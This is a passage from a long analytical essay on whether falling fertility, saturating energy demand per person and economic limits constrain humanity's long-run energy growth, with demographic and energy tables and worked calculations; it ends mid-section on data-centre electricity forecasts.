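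The projection depends heavily on the total fertility rate, which is the average number of children women would have over their lifetimes at current birth rates. Where mortality is low, a rate of about 2.1, called replacement fertility, keeps the population constant. The rate must be slightly above two because some girls die young and slightly more boys than girls are born. According to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), the world's rate fell from 4.8 in 1970 to 2.2 in 2024. The UN projects a rate of 2.1 in 2050 and 1.8 in 2100, with a 95% chance that the 2100 rate will be between 1.6 and 2.2.

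Africa is the only region where fertility is still well above replacement. Most of the figures below come from Pew Research Center's summary of UN data. Europe's current rate is from Intelpoint's *While Africa's total fertility rate remains the highest in 2025*, and the record-low American rate is from Chamie (2026), *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*.

| Region | Children per woman now | Projection for 2100 |
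|---|---|---|
| Africa | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Oceania | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Asia | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Northern America | 1.6 (United States) | About the same |
| Europe | 1.4 | Slightly higher |

More than two thirds of people live in countries where the fertility rate is below 2.1 births per woman, including India, China, the United States and Brazil. The rate is below 1.0 in China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine.

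Population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls to replacement, because past growth has left many young people who have not yet had children. The United Nations attributes 79% of the growth it expects by 2054 to this momentum. Annual births have already fallen, from 146 million in 2012 to 132 million in 2024.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a much earlier peak. In the abstract of *Terra Incognita*, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they write that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility. They separated a trend common to 236 countries from each country's own trend, and found that 219 of the national trends point downwards and none is levelling off. Their model has the population peaking at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News) in *新研究* (2026).

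The UN's recent errors lend some support to forecasts of a lower peak. In 2013 it projected a global fertility rate of 2.4 for 2024 and did not expect the world to reach replacement until 2073. It also assumes that fertility will rise slightly in the countries where it is now lowest, which has yet to happen in many of them. The disagreement hardly matters for long-run energy use, though, which depends much more on what happens after the peak. The difference between a peak of 9 billion and one of 10.3 billion equals about seven years of growth in energy use at 2% a year.

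### After 2100

Few demographers project beyond 2100. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes projections to 2300 by Samir KC, a researcher at the institute. In the central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman and the population falls to about 4.2 billion by 2300. The other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. An earlier study, described in Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, gave a wider range of 2 to 26 billion. That study assumed that world fertility would not stay as low as 1.2 for long, because people would act to avoid extinction.

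At today's energy use per person, even 26 billion people would use 64 terawatts, less than 1% of the Type I level. A population large enough to need a star's output would therefore be far larger than any these demographers consider.

The arithmetic of decline is simple. If fertility stays constant, each generation differs in size from the one before by the ratio of fertility to replacement, so after *k* generations

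**population = starting population × (fertility ÷ replacement)^*k***

If fertility stays at 1.6 births per woman and replacement is 2.07, each generation is 77% as large as its parents', and ten billion people become about 0.76 billion after ten generations, or roughly 300 years. The result is 0.84 billion if replacement is 2.05, and 0.66 billion if it is 2.1.

This is a population decline of about 0.86% a year. If total energy use grew by 1% a year over the same three centuries, it would rise twentyfold, but energy use per person would rise by a factor of 260.

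In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) did the calculation in more detail, tracking births, deaths and ages in 236 countries. They followed the UN's 2022 projections to 2100 and then moved every country gradually towards the same fertility rate. If that rate is 1.2 children per woman, as in East Asia today, the population falls to 1 billion by 2340 and 500 million by 2380. At 1.4, it reaches 1 billion in 2370. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and if fertility stays below replacement, no more than about 26 billion others ever will be, so about four fifths of all human births would already have happened.

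Spears and colleagues also modelled recoveries in fertility. If fertility starts returning to replacement in 2125, the population settles at about 8 billion. If the return starts in 2175, it could settle at only 2 to 4 billion, depending on how low fertility had fallen. In their main case, with fertility of 1.66 children per woman before the recovery, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7% smaller, and a thirty-year delay makes it 19% smaller. A return to replacement would stop the decline but not reverse it. For the population to grow again, women would have to keep averaging more than 2.1 children.

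These scenarios describe what would happen under chosen fertility rates, and Spears and colleagues do not offer them as predictions. Whether the decline could last ten generations depends on how persistent low fertility is.

### Has low fertility ever reversed?

Annual birth rates can mislead, because women who postpone children lower the rate now and may raise it later. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) therefore uses cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in the same year have had by the end of their childbearing years. Where cohort fertility has fallen to a low level, it has not rebounded. Subsidies and other policies to encourage births can have a large effect on annual birth rates but barely change how many children women have over their lives.

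Spears and colleagues report that in 27 countries, women born in some year since 1950 averaged fewer than 1.9 children, and that no later cohort in those countries has returned to an average of 2. This record is consistent, but it covers only about one generation since the fall, because women born in 1950 finished having children in the 1990s. The forecasts of near-extinction depend on fertility staying low for ten generations.

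Annual fertility rates have recovered from low levels at least once. According to the United Nations, Kazakhstan's rate was below 2.1 births per woman from 1996 to 2003 and above 3.0 from 2020 to 2023. The period of low fertility lasted only eight years, soon after the Soviet Union broke up, and some women may have postponed having children until conditions improved. Even so, Kazakhstan's recovery is a reason not to assume that low fertility is irreversible.

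Nobody has a good explanation for why fertility has fallen so widely. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the usual explanations don't fit, because the recent decline has been concentrated in poorer countries and among less educated women. They conjecture that the cause is modern life, organised around large employers and formal qualifications, which makes it harder to raise a third child and easier to have none. Fairly small changes in behaviour are enough to lower fertility substantially. If half of all women had one child fewer, the average would fall from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman.

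The paper's conclusion, which Sawyer (2026) reproduces in *New Paper*, gives expected fertility rates of about 1 child per woman in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe. Only very religious societies would keep rates as high as 1.8. According to the conclusion, AI or a change in the make-up of the population could alter these rates. Some researchers think the make-up is bound to change, because people who have many children leave more descendants than people who have few.

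### Inherited fertility

The UN assumes that fertility in countries where it has already fallen will tend towards a constant long-run level. *The Heritability of Fertility Makes World Population Stabilization Unlikely in the Foreseeable Future* (Collins and Page, 2019) replaces that assumption with a model in which children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more or fewer children. In this model, a larger share of each generation comes from large families, so average fertility rises.

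Suppose half of all women have one child each and the other half average 2.2, so that the average is 1.6. If daughters copied their mothers exactly, 69% of the next generation would come from the larger families, and the average would rise to 1.8. Two generations later it would be 2.1, and the population would be growing again.

Daughters copy their mothers much less closely than that. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that each additional sibling is associated with having about 4% more children, or about 3% after allowing for education and similar differences. At 4%, someone with two more siblings than average would have 1.73 children instead of 1.6. They would need between six and seven extra siblings to reach replacement fertility. The effect also fades over generations, because the extra 0.13 of a child gives each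 member of the next generation 0.13 more siblings, which raises their own fertility by only half a per cent.

Arenberg and colleagues replied to the heritability argument in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022). Spears and colleagues cite the paper's finding, from surveys in many countries, that fertility has been falling in essentially every population and subpopulation, including sixteen subdivisions of India. So even if children of large families always had more children than their neighbours, both groups could end up below replacement. Spears and colleagues also cite Vogl (2020), who calculated that the link between parents' and children's fertility is too weak to raise overall fertility by much.

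But these are averages over whole populations, and transmission may be far stronger in some small groups. The usual example is the Old Order Amish of North America, who have large families and keep most of their children in the community. A group like that could in principle outgrow everyone else.

Imagine that one person in 1,000 belongs to a group growing by 2% a year while the rest of the world shrinks by 0.5% a year. The ratio between them starts at 1 to 999 and grows by 2.5% a year, so the group makes up half the population after

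ln(999) ÷ 0.025 ≈ 276 years.

The world's population would fall from ten billion to about 4.1 billion after 220 years and pass ten billion again after about 335. A long decline could therefore be followed by growth. But for the group to grow by 2% a year, it would need to average nearly four children per woman for nine generations without losing any members.

Suppose that a fraction *d* of the members leave each year and have families as small as everyone else's. The group then grows by 2% minus *d* a year, while the leavers add to the rest of the population. In the long run, the group's share of the total population approaches 1 − *d*/0.025.

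| Members leaving each year | Loss over a 30-year generation | Group's growth | Years until it is half the population | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2% | 276 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 1.5% | 360 | 80% |
| 1% | 26% | 1% | 534 | 60% |
| 1.5% | 36% | 0.5% | Never | 40% |
| 2% | 45% | None | Never | 20% |

If a quarter of each generation leaves, the group takes almost twice as long to reach half the population. If more than about 31% leave, it never does. World population would still eventually grow even if the group never became a majority, as long as more children stayed in it than were needed to replace their parents. The group would then keep growing, and those who left would keep replenishing the rest of the population.

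Treating people who leave a religion as if they had never belonged may be roughly accurate. *Fertility in Advanced Societies*, a review, cites research by Rijken and Liefbroer in which the child's own religiousness fully accounts for the influence of the parents' family. If so, a daughter who leaves her parents' religion would no longer tend to follow their family size.

The example assumes that a group's habits stay fixed for centuries, which is doubtful. In 1994, four in ten countries had fertility of at least 4.0 births per woman, and the United Nations reports that a third of those are now below 2.1. These countries lost the four-child norm within thirty years, a tenth of the time the example needs it to last. A close-knit minority might keep its habits longer than a country does, but living apart would become harder as it grew.

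But only one group has to succeed, and many could try. If one did, and kept growing at 2% a year from ten million members, after about 475 years it would reach 130 billion, the most people Mullan and Haqq-Misra think the Earth could feed. After about 1,900 years, it would need the Sun's whole output to supply its members with today's average of 2,460 watts each. They might use much less, though, if they kept their large families by staying away from modern life.

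### More energy, fewer births

Dyson's case for energy-hungry civilisations relied on Malthus's idea that more resources lead to more people. Differences between countries today point the other way. DeLong, Burger and Hamilton (2010), in *Current Demographics Suggest Future Energy Supplies Will Be Inadequate*, compared energy use per person in 2003 with population growth between 2000 and 2005. They fitted the line

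**yearly growth rate = 0.0553 − 0.0058 × ln(watts per person)**

Population growth is 0.4 percentage points lower for each doubling of energy use per person. Birth rates and death rates both fall as energy use rises, but birth rates fall faster. Growth reaches zero at about 13,100 watts per person, with a 95% confidence interval of 10,600 to 21,150. Energy use accounts for roughly half the variation in population growth between countries.

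DeLong and colleagues concluded that the world would not have enough energy for its population to level off by mid-century. They thought birth rates might rise again if energy ran short.

DeLong and colleagues' threshold now looks much too high. World fertility has fallen almost to replacement, with energy use averaging 2,460 watts per person. Bangladesh uses about 335 watts per person, and the United Nations expects its fertility to fall below 2.1 children per woman within thirty years. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?* describes such countries as getting old before they get rich. Part of the problem is that DeLong and colleagues measured population growth, which also reflects migration and momentum. Momentum keeps a country with many young adults growing for decades after families become small.

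The pattern also does not show that energy use itself lowers birth rates. Countries that use more energy tend to have better schools, higher incomes and easier access to contraception, and any of these could be the cause. DeLong and colleagues admit that they do not know why births fall as energy use rises.

It would be a mistake to extend the line to the energy use of a Kardashev civilisation. DeLong and colleagues left out the oil states of the Middle East, whose populations grew much faster than the line implies. These include some of the heaviest energy users in the world, so the fit is least reliable at the top of its range. Beyond that range it becomes absurd. Their separate line for births is

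birth rate = 0.0775 − 0.0074 × ln(watts per person),

which reaches zero at about 35,000 watts. On their line for deaths, nobody dies above about 700,000 watts. At 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts per person, which is the Sun's output shared among ten billion people, there would be minus 205 births a year for every 1,000 people.

The link between wealth and low fertility may already be weakening. Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, points out that Europe now has higher fertility than Thailand, and Tokyo higher fertility than Mexico City. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think the richest nations may end up with the highest rates, though still below replacement. Lutz and Marois, in a commentary described in IIASA's *Is low fertility really an economic threat?*, find no support in the data for the belief that fertility rebounds as societies develop. Abundant energy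 has not so far led people to have more children.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

A shrinking population might also hold down energy use per person. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones starts from the standard economic idea that living standards rise because people make discoveries that everyone can use, so a smaller population makes fewer discoveries.

In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If the population shrinks by a fraction *η* each year, the growth rate of knowledge shrinks by the same fraction, and all the future growth adds up to a finite amount. Living standards that start out growing at a rate *g* are eventually multiplied by

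e^(*g*/*η*)

and then stop rising. With initial growth of 2% a year and a population falling by 0.86% a year, they end up about ten times higher.

Discoveries may also become harder to make as the easy ones run out. Jones allows for this with a parameter *β*, which is larger the faster new ideas get harder to find. If discoveries are otherwise proportional to population, the final multiple is

(1 + *βg*/*η*)^(1/*β*).

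For *β* = 3 and the same rates as before, living standards only double while the population shrinks towards zero. If the population instead grew by 1% a year, living standards would keep rising forever, at a long-run rate of 1% divided by *β*, or about 0.33% a year.

The model does not include energy use, but it is easy to add. Suppose energy use per person starts at 2,460 watts when the population peaks at ten billion and then rises in step with living standards. After ten generations at 1.6 children per woman, total energy use would be about 16 terawatts in the simplest version of the model and under 4 terawatts with *β* = 3, compared with 20 terawatts today. Energy use per person also depends on population in this model, so a falling population is a more serious obstacle to growth than the head count alone suggests.

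Jones also argues that people have fewer children than would be best for society, because they do not take into account the discoveries those children might make for everyone else. A policy that corrected for this could restore growth, but if it came too late, even the best policy might not prevent stagnation.

Jones's result is less certain than the equations make it look. A smaller population could put a larger share of its people into research, which would delay the slowdown but could not prevent it, since the share cannot exceed 100%. If machines could do research, new ideas would no longer depend on population. Lutz and Marois argue that persistently low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable. They and Jones could both be right, because a country can prosper with few births for decades, while the stagnation Jones describes takes centuries. Energy use per person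 could also keep rising without new discoveries if people bought more of what already exists.

### Longer lives and artificial wombs

Longer lives would do little to slow population decline. Spears and colleagues assumed that life expectancy would rise to 100 years and found that raising it to 120 made little difference. Most of the extra years come after people have finished having children, so they don't make the next generation larger.

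Even an end to death would not produce unlimited growth by itself. Suppose that nobody died after the population reached ten billion, and that births began at 120 million a year and fell by 0.86% annually. Births from then on would total 120 million ÷ 0.0086, or about 14 billion, so the population would level off at about 24 billion. But if people also stayed fertile, one child per woman per century would be enough for growth of about 0.5% a year.

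Artificial wombs would remove the physical burden of pregnancy and let people have children later in life. This could raise birth rates, because people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they want, according to the United Nations. But a child would still need about two decades of care, which is a large part of why having another is expensive. The technology would lead to rapid population growth only if somebody, perhaps a government, wanted far more children than parents do and was prepared to raise them.

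### What would settle the question

The clearest sign of a recovery in birth rates would be a large country where the average number of children women have over their lifetimes had fallen well below two and then returned to more than 2.1. The higher average would need to last through at least one further generation, because a single rise could come from a temporary baby boom. No such return has happened in any of the 27 countries that Spears and colleagues examined.

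To test the argument about inheritance, demographers would have to follow high-fertility groups for several generations and record how many children their members have and how many of those children stay in the group. The evidence will be stronger once such a group makes up a tenth of a country rather than a thousandth, because it can then no longer rely on being small and separate. If its fertility stayed near four children per woman and less than a quarter of each generation left, the case for renewed population growth would be strong.

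Women born in 2010 will have finished having children by about 2055, close to when Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak. By then it should be fairly clear whether their forecast of the peak was better than the UN's. It will take much longer to tell a permanent decline from a dip that lasts two centuries.

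## Will each person keep using more energy?

Once the population stops growing, total energy use can rise only if each person uses more.

### Splitting the growth since 1965

Logarithms show how much of the growth since 1965 came from each factor, because they turn the product of population and use per person into a sum:

**ln(rise in total) = ln(rise in population) + ln(rise in use per person)**

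By 2024, population had grown by a factor of 2.45 and total power use by a factor of 4.07. Population growth therefore accounted for ln(2.45) ÷ ln(4.07), or 64%, of the growth in power use, and rising use per person accounted for the other 36%.

Energy use per person has risen by an average of 0.86% a year since 1965. If it kept rising at that rate and the population stayed constant, humanity would take more than 3,500 years to use energy as fast as the Sun emits it. It would take about 1,500 years at the 2% annual growth rate of total energy use.

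Growth has recently been even slower. Energy supply per person grew by 0.4% a year from 2015 to 2025, according to the Energy Institute's 2026 review, although it grew by 0.8% in 2025. At 0.4% a year, energy use would take more than 7,500 years to reach the Sun's output.

### A straight line or an exponential?

Gurovich compared the straight line and the exponential fitted to the sixty yearly totals, using a score that estimates how well each would predict new data. The line scored 5.5 points better, but the standard error of that difference was about 18 points, so the comparison doesn't show which would predict better.

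Gurovich nevertheless concludes that growth has been "sub-exponential", meaning slower than a fixed percentage rate, and that no civilisation on such a path would reach Type II. This doesn't follow, because data that fit a line and an exponential about equally well are not evidence for one over the other.

Gurovich also points out that energy use fell in years such as 2009 and 2020, which growth by a fixed percentage can't reproduce, but neither can a rising straight line. Years of high and low growth also tend to cluster, with a correlation of 0.35 between one year's growth and the next. Growth that clusters in this way can still average a steady percentage over centuries.

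The same figures contain better evidence of a slowdown. Energy use rose by a factor of 4.07 in 59 years, an average of 2.4% a year, whereas the fitted rate of 2.01% a year would have produced a factor of 3.3. The Energy Institute's figure for the latest decade is 1.4% a year. Gurovich may therefore be right that percentage growth has been falling, though the tie between the curves is not a reason to think so.

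The fitted rate is also less certain than Gurovich's margin of 0.03 percentage points suggests. Gurovich acknowledges that the margin is too narrow, because the yearly figures are not independent. Counting wind, solar, hydroelectric and nuclear power as the amount of fossil fuel they replace lowers the rate to 1.85%, a change of five times the margin.

The paper is also inconsistent about when the exponential would reach the Sun's output. The text gives about 3,500 years from now, but the table gives the year 3547, which is only about 1,500 years away.

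Kardashev's 1964 paper quoted a forecast, based on a 1948 book by Putnam, that energy use would grow by 3–4% a year for the next sixty years, which would raise it to six to ten times its starting level. Like von Hoerner's 7%, this was too high, so forecasters have overestimated growth even over a few decades.

### Where well-being stops improving

One reason to expect energy use per person to level off is that extra energy seems to do people less and less good. Kopparapu and colleagues take the 75 gigajoules a year they count as enough from *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (Jackson and colleagues, 2022), which examined nine measures of health, prosperity and environment, including life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness, food supply and access to sanitation. The data covered 140 countries from 1971 to 2018, according to Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy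 use provides little benefit for health* (2022).

For each measure, the group identified the best performance among countries at each level of energy use, and the level at which that best performance stopped improving. Eight of the nine measures rose steeply and then levelled off between 10 and 75 gigajoules per person a year, or 320 to 2,380 watts. Five levelled off by 30 gigajoules. Air quality was the exception and kept improving up to 125 gigajoules, perhaps because countries tend to burn dirty fuels first and clean up once they are rich.

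The world average in the study was 79 gigajoules per person. Jackson and colleagues calculate that sharing this equally could give everyone at least 95% of the best performance on every measure, provided nothing else limited them. The average is still about 78 gigajoules, but it is very unequally shared.

The method follows the best performers, so 75 gigajoules is the level at which a country can do about as well as any other, though many countries at that level do worse. Some of the levelling off also comes from the limits of the measures themselves. Access to sanitation cannot exceed 100% and infant mortality cannot fall below zero, so both must stop improving even if more energy might still be useful.

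Other researchers put the threshold higher. In *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues cite work in which social benefits level off only above 100 to 150 gigajoules per person a year, or 3,200 to 4,800 watts. They also note that countries with good social outcomes appear to use more energy once researchers count the energy used to make their imports. A threshold twice as high makes little difference to long-run growth.

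People may also want more energy than benefits them. Jackson's co-author Anders Ahlström compares energy to income, saying, "Excess energy supply has marginal returns." But many people with high incomes still try to earn more.

### The least people could live on

Millward-Hopkins and colleagues listed what a decent life requires and added up the energy needed to provide it, instead of comparing countries. Their list for each person includes 15 square metres of living space, 50 litres of water a day, four kilograms of new clothes a year and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Everyone over ten has a phone, and each household of four has a laptop. The total also covers schools, hospitals, roads and the factories that make these goods.

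With the most efficient technology available, this would take an average of 15.3 gigajoules per person in 2050, or 485 watts. The whole world would use 149 exajoules a year, over 60% less than it does now. National averages would range only from about 13 to 18.4 gigajoules, depending on climate, age and population density. If people had more space, flew more, wasted more food and used less advanced technology, the average would rise to about 40 gigajoules, or 1,270 watts.

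These are amounts of final energy, the energy delivered to users after losses in power stations and refineries. Jackson's 75 gigajoules is primary energy, which includes those losses, so the gap between the two estimates is smaller than it looks. Estimates based on such lists also tend to be too low, because researchers are more likely to leave something out than to count it twice. Inequality raises the requirement too, as *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living* reports.

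The estimates have stayed low even though they now cover more needs. In 1985, Goldemberg and colleagues put basic needs "and much more" at about 30 gigajoules of final energy. In 2019, Rao and colleagues added computers, phones, education and healthcare, and still got only 12 to 24 gigajoules for India, Brazil and South Africa. *Energy requirements for securing wellbeing in Switzerland and the space for affluence* gives a range of about 10 to 30 gigajoules for recent studies.

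So new needs do not have to raise energy use, but hardly anyone aims for the minimum. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimate that people used about 5 gigajoules each in the late Stone Age, just over 20 in 1850 and 80 today. Of the 119 countries they compared, about 100 already use more than the minimum, and most of the richer ones use several times more.

### What rich countries have done

People in rich countries can afford far more energy than the minimum, so their energy use is a better guide to how much people want. The table shows the Energy Institute's figures, which exclude firewood, converted to watts per person.

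| | 2015 | 2025 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8,890 | 8,560 | −0.4% |
| South Korea | 7,560 | 7,960 | +0.5% |
| Japan | 4,670 | 4,240 | −1.0% |
| European Union | 4,180 | 3,680 | −1.3% |
| China | 2,690 | 3,630 | +3.1% |
| India | 650 | 850 | +2.6% |
| Africa | 460 | 450 | −0.4% |
| World | 2,220 | 2,310 | +0.4% |

Energy use per person has fallen in most rich countries, but this could be because they moved their factories abroad and now import the goods. Our World in Data's *How much energy do countries consume when we take offshoring into account?* (2021) tests this by subtracting the energy used to make each country's exports and adding the energy used to make its imports. The correction raises energy use by around 10–15% in the United States and much of Europe. In Germany the gap was 15% in 2020 and had not changed much over time, so corrected use was also fairly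 flat. Corrected use has also levelled off or fallen in Sweden, according to Our World in Data.

Millward-Hopkins and colleagues are more sceptical. They write that when a country's economy appears to grow without using more energy, this is usually because the statistics leave out the energy used to make its imports. That may be true of some countries, but if the gap stays at 15%, energy use is higher than the statistics show but grows no faster.

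A change in energy sources explains more of the fall. The Energy Institute counts the fuel that goes into a coal or gas plant, but for wind and solar it counts only the electricity that comes out. The average fuel-burning plant is 41% efficient, so replacing it with wind turbines cuts the recorded energy by 59% even if customers use as much electricity as before. If the EU had used fuel to generate the 852 terawatt-hours it got from wind and solar in 2025, its energy supply would have been about 8% higher. Use per person fell by 12% over the decade, so the switch accounts for at most about two thirds of the fall, and the true share is smaller because the EU already had some wind and solar power in 2015.

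Much of the decline therefore comes from getting more out of each joule. Only about a third of the world's energy supply ends up as useful heat, light and motion, so perfect conversion would about triple what people get from the same supply. If people wanted 1% more each year, that would meet the extra demand for about 110 years. Better insulation and lighter vehicles could extend this period. Energy use per person could therefore stay flat for a century even if people kept wanting more heat, light and motion.

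Prices also affect energy use. World oil consumption grew by 7.8% a year before 1973, and by 2.2% a year between the first oil shock and the second in 1979. Oil use in the EU, the UK and Japan has not exceeded its 1979 level since. Some of this saving came from people who wanted more energy but would not pay for it, so cheaper energy might make energy use grow again.

Countries with abundant energy give some idea of what might happen then. Iceland, which has plentiful geothermal and hydroelectric power, used 23,600 watts per person in 2025, and gas-rich Qatar used 22,700, both about ten times the world average. Yet from 2015 to 2025, use per person fell by 0.9% a year in Iceland and 2.1% a year in Qatar. Qatar's total use rose slightly while its population grew by almost 30%, so the fall there may have more to do with who moved to the country than with people having all the energy they want.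 Industry uses much of the energy in such countries, so these figures are a poor guide to how much residents would choose to use.

Energy for Growth Hub's *High-Income Low-Energy Countries Don't Exist* (2024) plots income against electricity use per person and finds no country with high income and low use. But equally rich countries can use very different amounts of energy. Visualizing Energy's *What is the relationship between energy use and economic output?* reports that the average Dane uses 80% less energy than the average Icelander. Prosperity seems to require a minimum amount of energy, and use above that minimum depends on climate, industry and policy.

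### Rebound

Better efficiency does not always reduce energy use, because it also makes energy cheaper to use. Economists call the resulting increase in use the rebound effect. It follows from a simple relation:

**energy use = services used ÷ efficiency**

Suppose cars become twice as efficient. If people drive as far as before, they use half as much fuel. If cheaper driving leads them to drive 20% further, they use 60% as much fuel as before (1.2 ÷ 2), so this rebound cancels a fifth of the expected saving. If they drive more than twice as far, they use more fuel than before.

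Millward-Hopkins and colleagues argue that efficiency gains since the industrial revolution have mostly raised productivity and allowed more growth. People can also use the gains to get a better product instead of saving energy. Passenger aircraft in the 2000s were only as efficient as those of the 1950s, because airlines had replaced propeller planes with faster jets.

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy reports that the energy needed per dollar of output across the whole economy has fallen by about 1.1% a year, while total energy use has risen by roughly 2% a year. So efficiency gains have not been enough to stop growth in energy use. We can't tell from these totals how much of that growth came from rebound, though, because growing populations and incomes would have raised energy use anyway.

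Rebound cannot keep energy use growing for ever, because it depends on continuing gains in efficiency. Electric motors already convert 80–90% of the energy they use into motion, and Murphy puts LED lamps within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Once efficiency stops improving, energy use per person will keep growing only if people have another reason to use more.

### A holiday on Mars

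Space travel could be such a reason, because there is always a faster trip to want. Suppose that everyone takes a return trip to Mars each year, and that each passenger's share of the ship has a mass of 10 tonnes. The ship has to speed up and slow down in each direction, so the energy per passenger is four times the kinetic energy:

4 × ½*mv*² = 2*mv*²

At 100 kilometres a second, this is 2 × 10¹⁴ joules. Spread over a year, that is 6.3 megawatts per person, about 2,600 times today's average. Each leg would take 26 days at Mars's average distance of about 225 million kilometres.

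The table shows how much energy faster trips would require. It assumes perfect engines and ignores acceleration time and the energy used to move fuel. The two fastest rows use the relativistic formula for kinetic energy, and the last column is for ten billion people.

| Speed | Time each way | Watts per person | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/s | 26 days | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 1 part in 6 billion |
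| 1,000 km/s | 2.6 days | 6.3 × 10⁸ | 1 part in 60 million |
| 10% of light speed | 2 hours | 5.7 × 10¹¹ | 1 part in 67,000 |
| 99.9996% of light speed | 12.5 minutes | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | All of it |

If ten billion people each took even the slowest of these trips once a year, their energy use would reach 6.3 × 10¹⁶ watts, six times the Type I level. People could reasonably want an annual holiday on Mars, so their wants could carry humanity past Type I. This counts against the view that demand must level off near today's use.

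Reaching Type II through faster travel is much harder to imagine. Once the journey takes two hours, the remaining 99.998% of the Sun's output could save each traveller less than two hours each way, and the acceleration would kill them. People could put unlimited energy into speed and still save only a limited amount of time. Other uses may not have such diminishing returns, but anyone who expects each person to use 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts would have to identify one.

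### Can an economy grow without more energy?

People might still need ever more energy if using more were the only way to keep getting richer. Murphy thinks economic growth cannot continue for long once energy use stops growing. He first made the argument in *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) on Do the Math, and the 2022 article gives it in full.

Suppose energy and materials stop growing when they account for half the economy. The other half consists of activities such as counselling, art dealing and gambling, which need few physical resources. If the economy keeps growing by 2.3% a year, it becomes ten times larger in a century. All of that growth has to come from the non-physical part, so the physical share falls from 50% to 5% after 100 years and to 0.5% after 200. Food, energy and materials would eventually cost almost nothing compared with people's incomes.

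Murphy finds this impossible, because nobody can live without these things and their supply is limited. If they became cheap enough, one person could buy them all and raise the price. There must then be some smallest share of income that people spend on them, which limits the whole economy:

**largest economy = physical output ÷ smallest physical share**

If the physical share of the economy can't fall below 25%, the economy doubles once and stops growing after about 30 years. Murphy admits that 25% is arbitrary. A floor of 1% would let the economy grow fiftyfold over 170 years, and a floor of 0.01% would allow 370 years of growth. So almost any floor would end growth within a few centuries.

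The economist Noah Smith rejected the idea of a floor in a 2012 reply to an earlier version of the argument, reposted on his blog Noahpinion. He argued that air is also essential and finite, yet it is free and nobody has cornered the market in it. Anyone who tried would drive up the price with their own purchases and probably lose money when they sold. Smith also argued that people could keep creating value in virtual worlds, where a simulated apple needs far less energy than a real one. Murphy had objected that some people would refuse to live that way, but Smith answered that the economy would still grow if everyone else's lives kept improving.

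Smith is right that a single buyer would probably fail. But air is free because there is far more of it than anyone wants to breathe. In Murphy's scenario, the energy supply has reached its limit and might still fall well short of what people want to use.

The outcome depends on what people want as they grow richer. If they have all the energy they want, they will spend their extra income on other things, energy's share of spending will shrink, and the economy can keep growing. If they all want faster trips to Mars, they will bid against one another for a fixed supply, and energy will stay expensive however rich they get. Murphy's limit would then hold, and economic growth would end, even if no one cornered the market. But this unlimited demand would also drive a civilisation to look for a larger supply of energy.

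Murphy and Smith disagree partly about words. Murphy accepts that people could go on gaining knowledge and improving their lives with flat energy use, but calls this "development". Smith replies that economists would call it growth. Smith also expects growth to end eventually, because people will be satisfied, perhaps after using technology to change their own desires. He doubts economists' usual assumption that people will always want more of something.

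History partly supports both views. According to the Energy Institute, the world economy has grown 14-fold in 75 years and energy use sixfold, so each joule now supports about 2.3 times as much output. Output can therefore grow faster than energy use, but the world has not yet had a long period of economic growth without growth in energy use.

### What would settle the question

Much cheaper energy would be the best test of whether people in rich countries have enough of it. If prices fell by half and stayed there for decades while use per person remained flat, high prices could not be limiting use. Researchers would need to count the energy used to make imported goods. They would also need to measure useful energy, since more efficient machines can meet a growing demand for heat, light and motion without using more energy.

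China may show sooner whether energy use per person levels off. Its use per person is now almost equal to the EU's, and at 2025 growth rates would pass it in 2026. If China levels off near 3,700 watts per person and other countries do the same, ten billion people would use about 37 terawatts. If all countries instead reach the American level, the total would be more than twice as high.

A few more decades of data should also show which of Gurovich's two curves fits better. The straight line reaches about 27 terawatts by 2054, and the exponential about 37. Dividing the actual total by the population will show whether any acceleration came from each person using more energy.

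The key evidence in the dispute between Murphy and Smith would be the share of income that people spend on energy, food and materials after energy use stops growing. Murphy expects that share to stop falling within a century. If it kept falling for several centuries while people continued to get richer, he would be wrong.

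## Does growth in energy use need more people?

Machines already use most of the world's energy, but nearly all of them do work that people want, so the energy a steel furnace uses counts towards its customers' energy use. The per-person test is persuasive because ten billion people would struggle to find uses for a star's output. It stops being persuasive if machines can use energy for their own purposes, or for a few owners with enormous projects. Total use could then keep growing even if birth rates stayed low and most people had all the energy they wanted.

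### Data centres and electricity

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, or about 7 watts for each person on Earth.

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith forecast that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. They start from 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and assume growth of 15% a year, the average of the last five years. The time until the two are equal is

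**years = ln(other use ÷ data-centre use) ÷ difference in growth rates**

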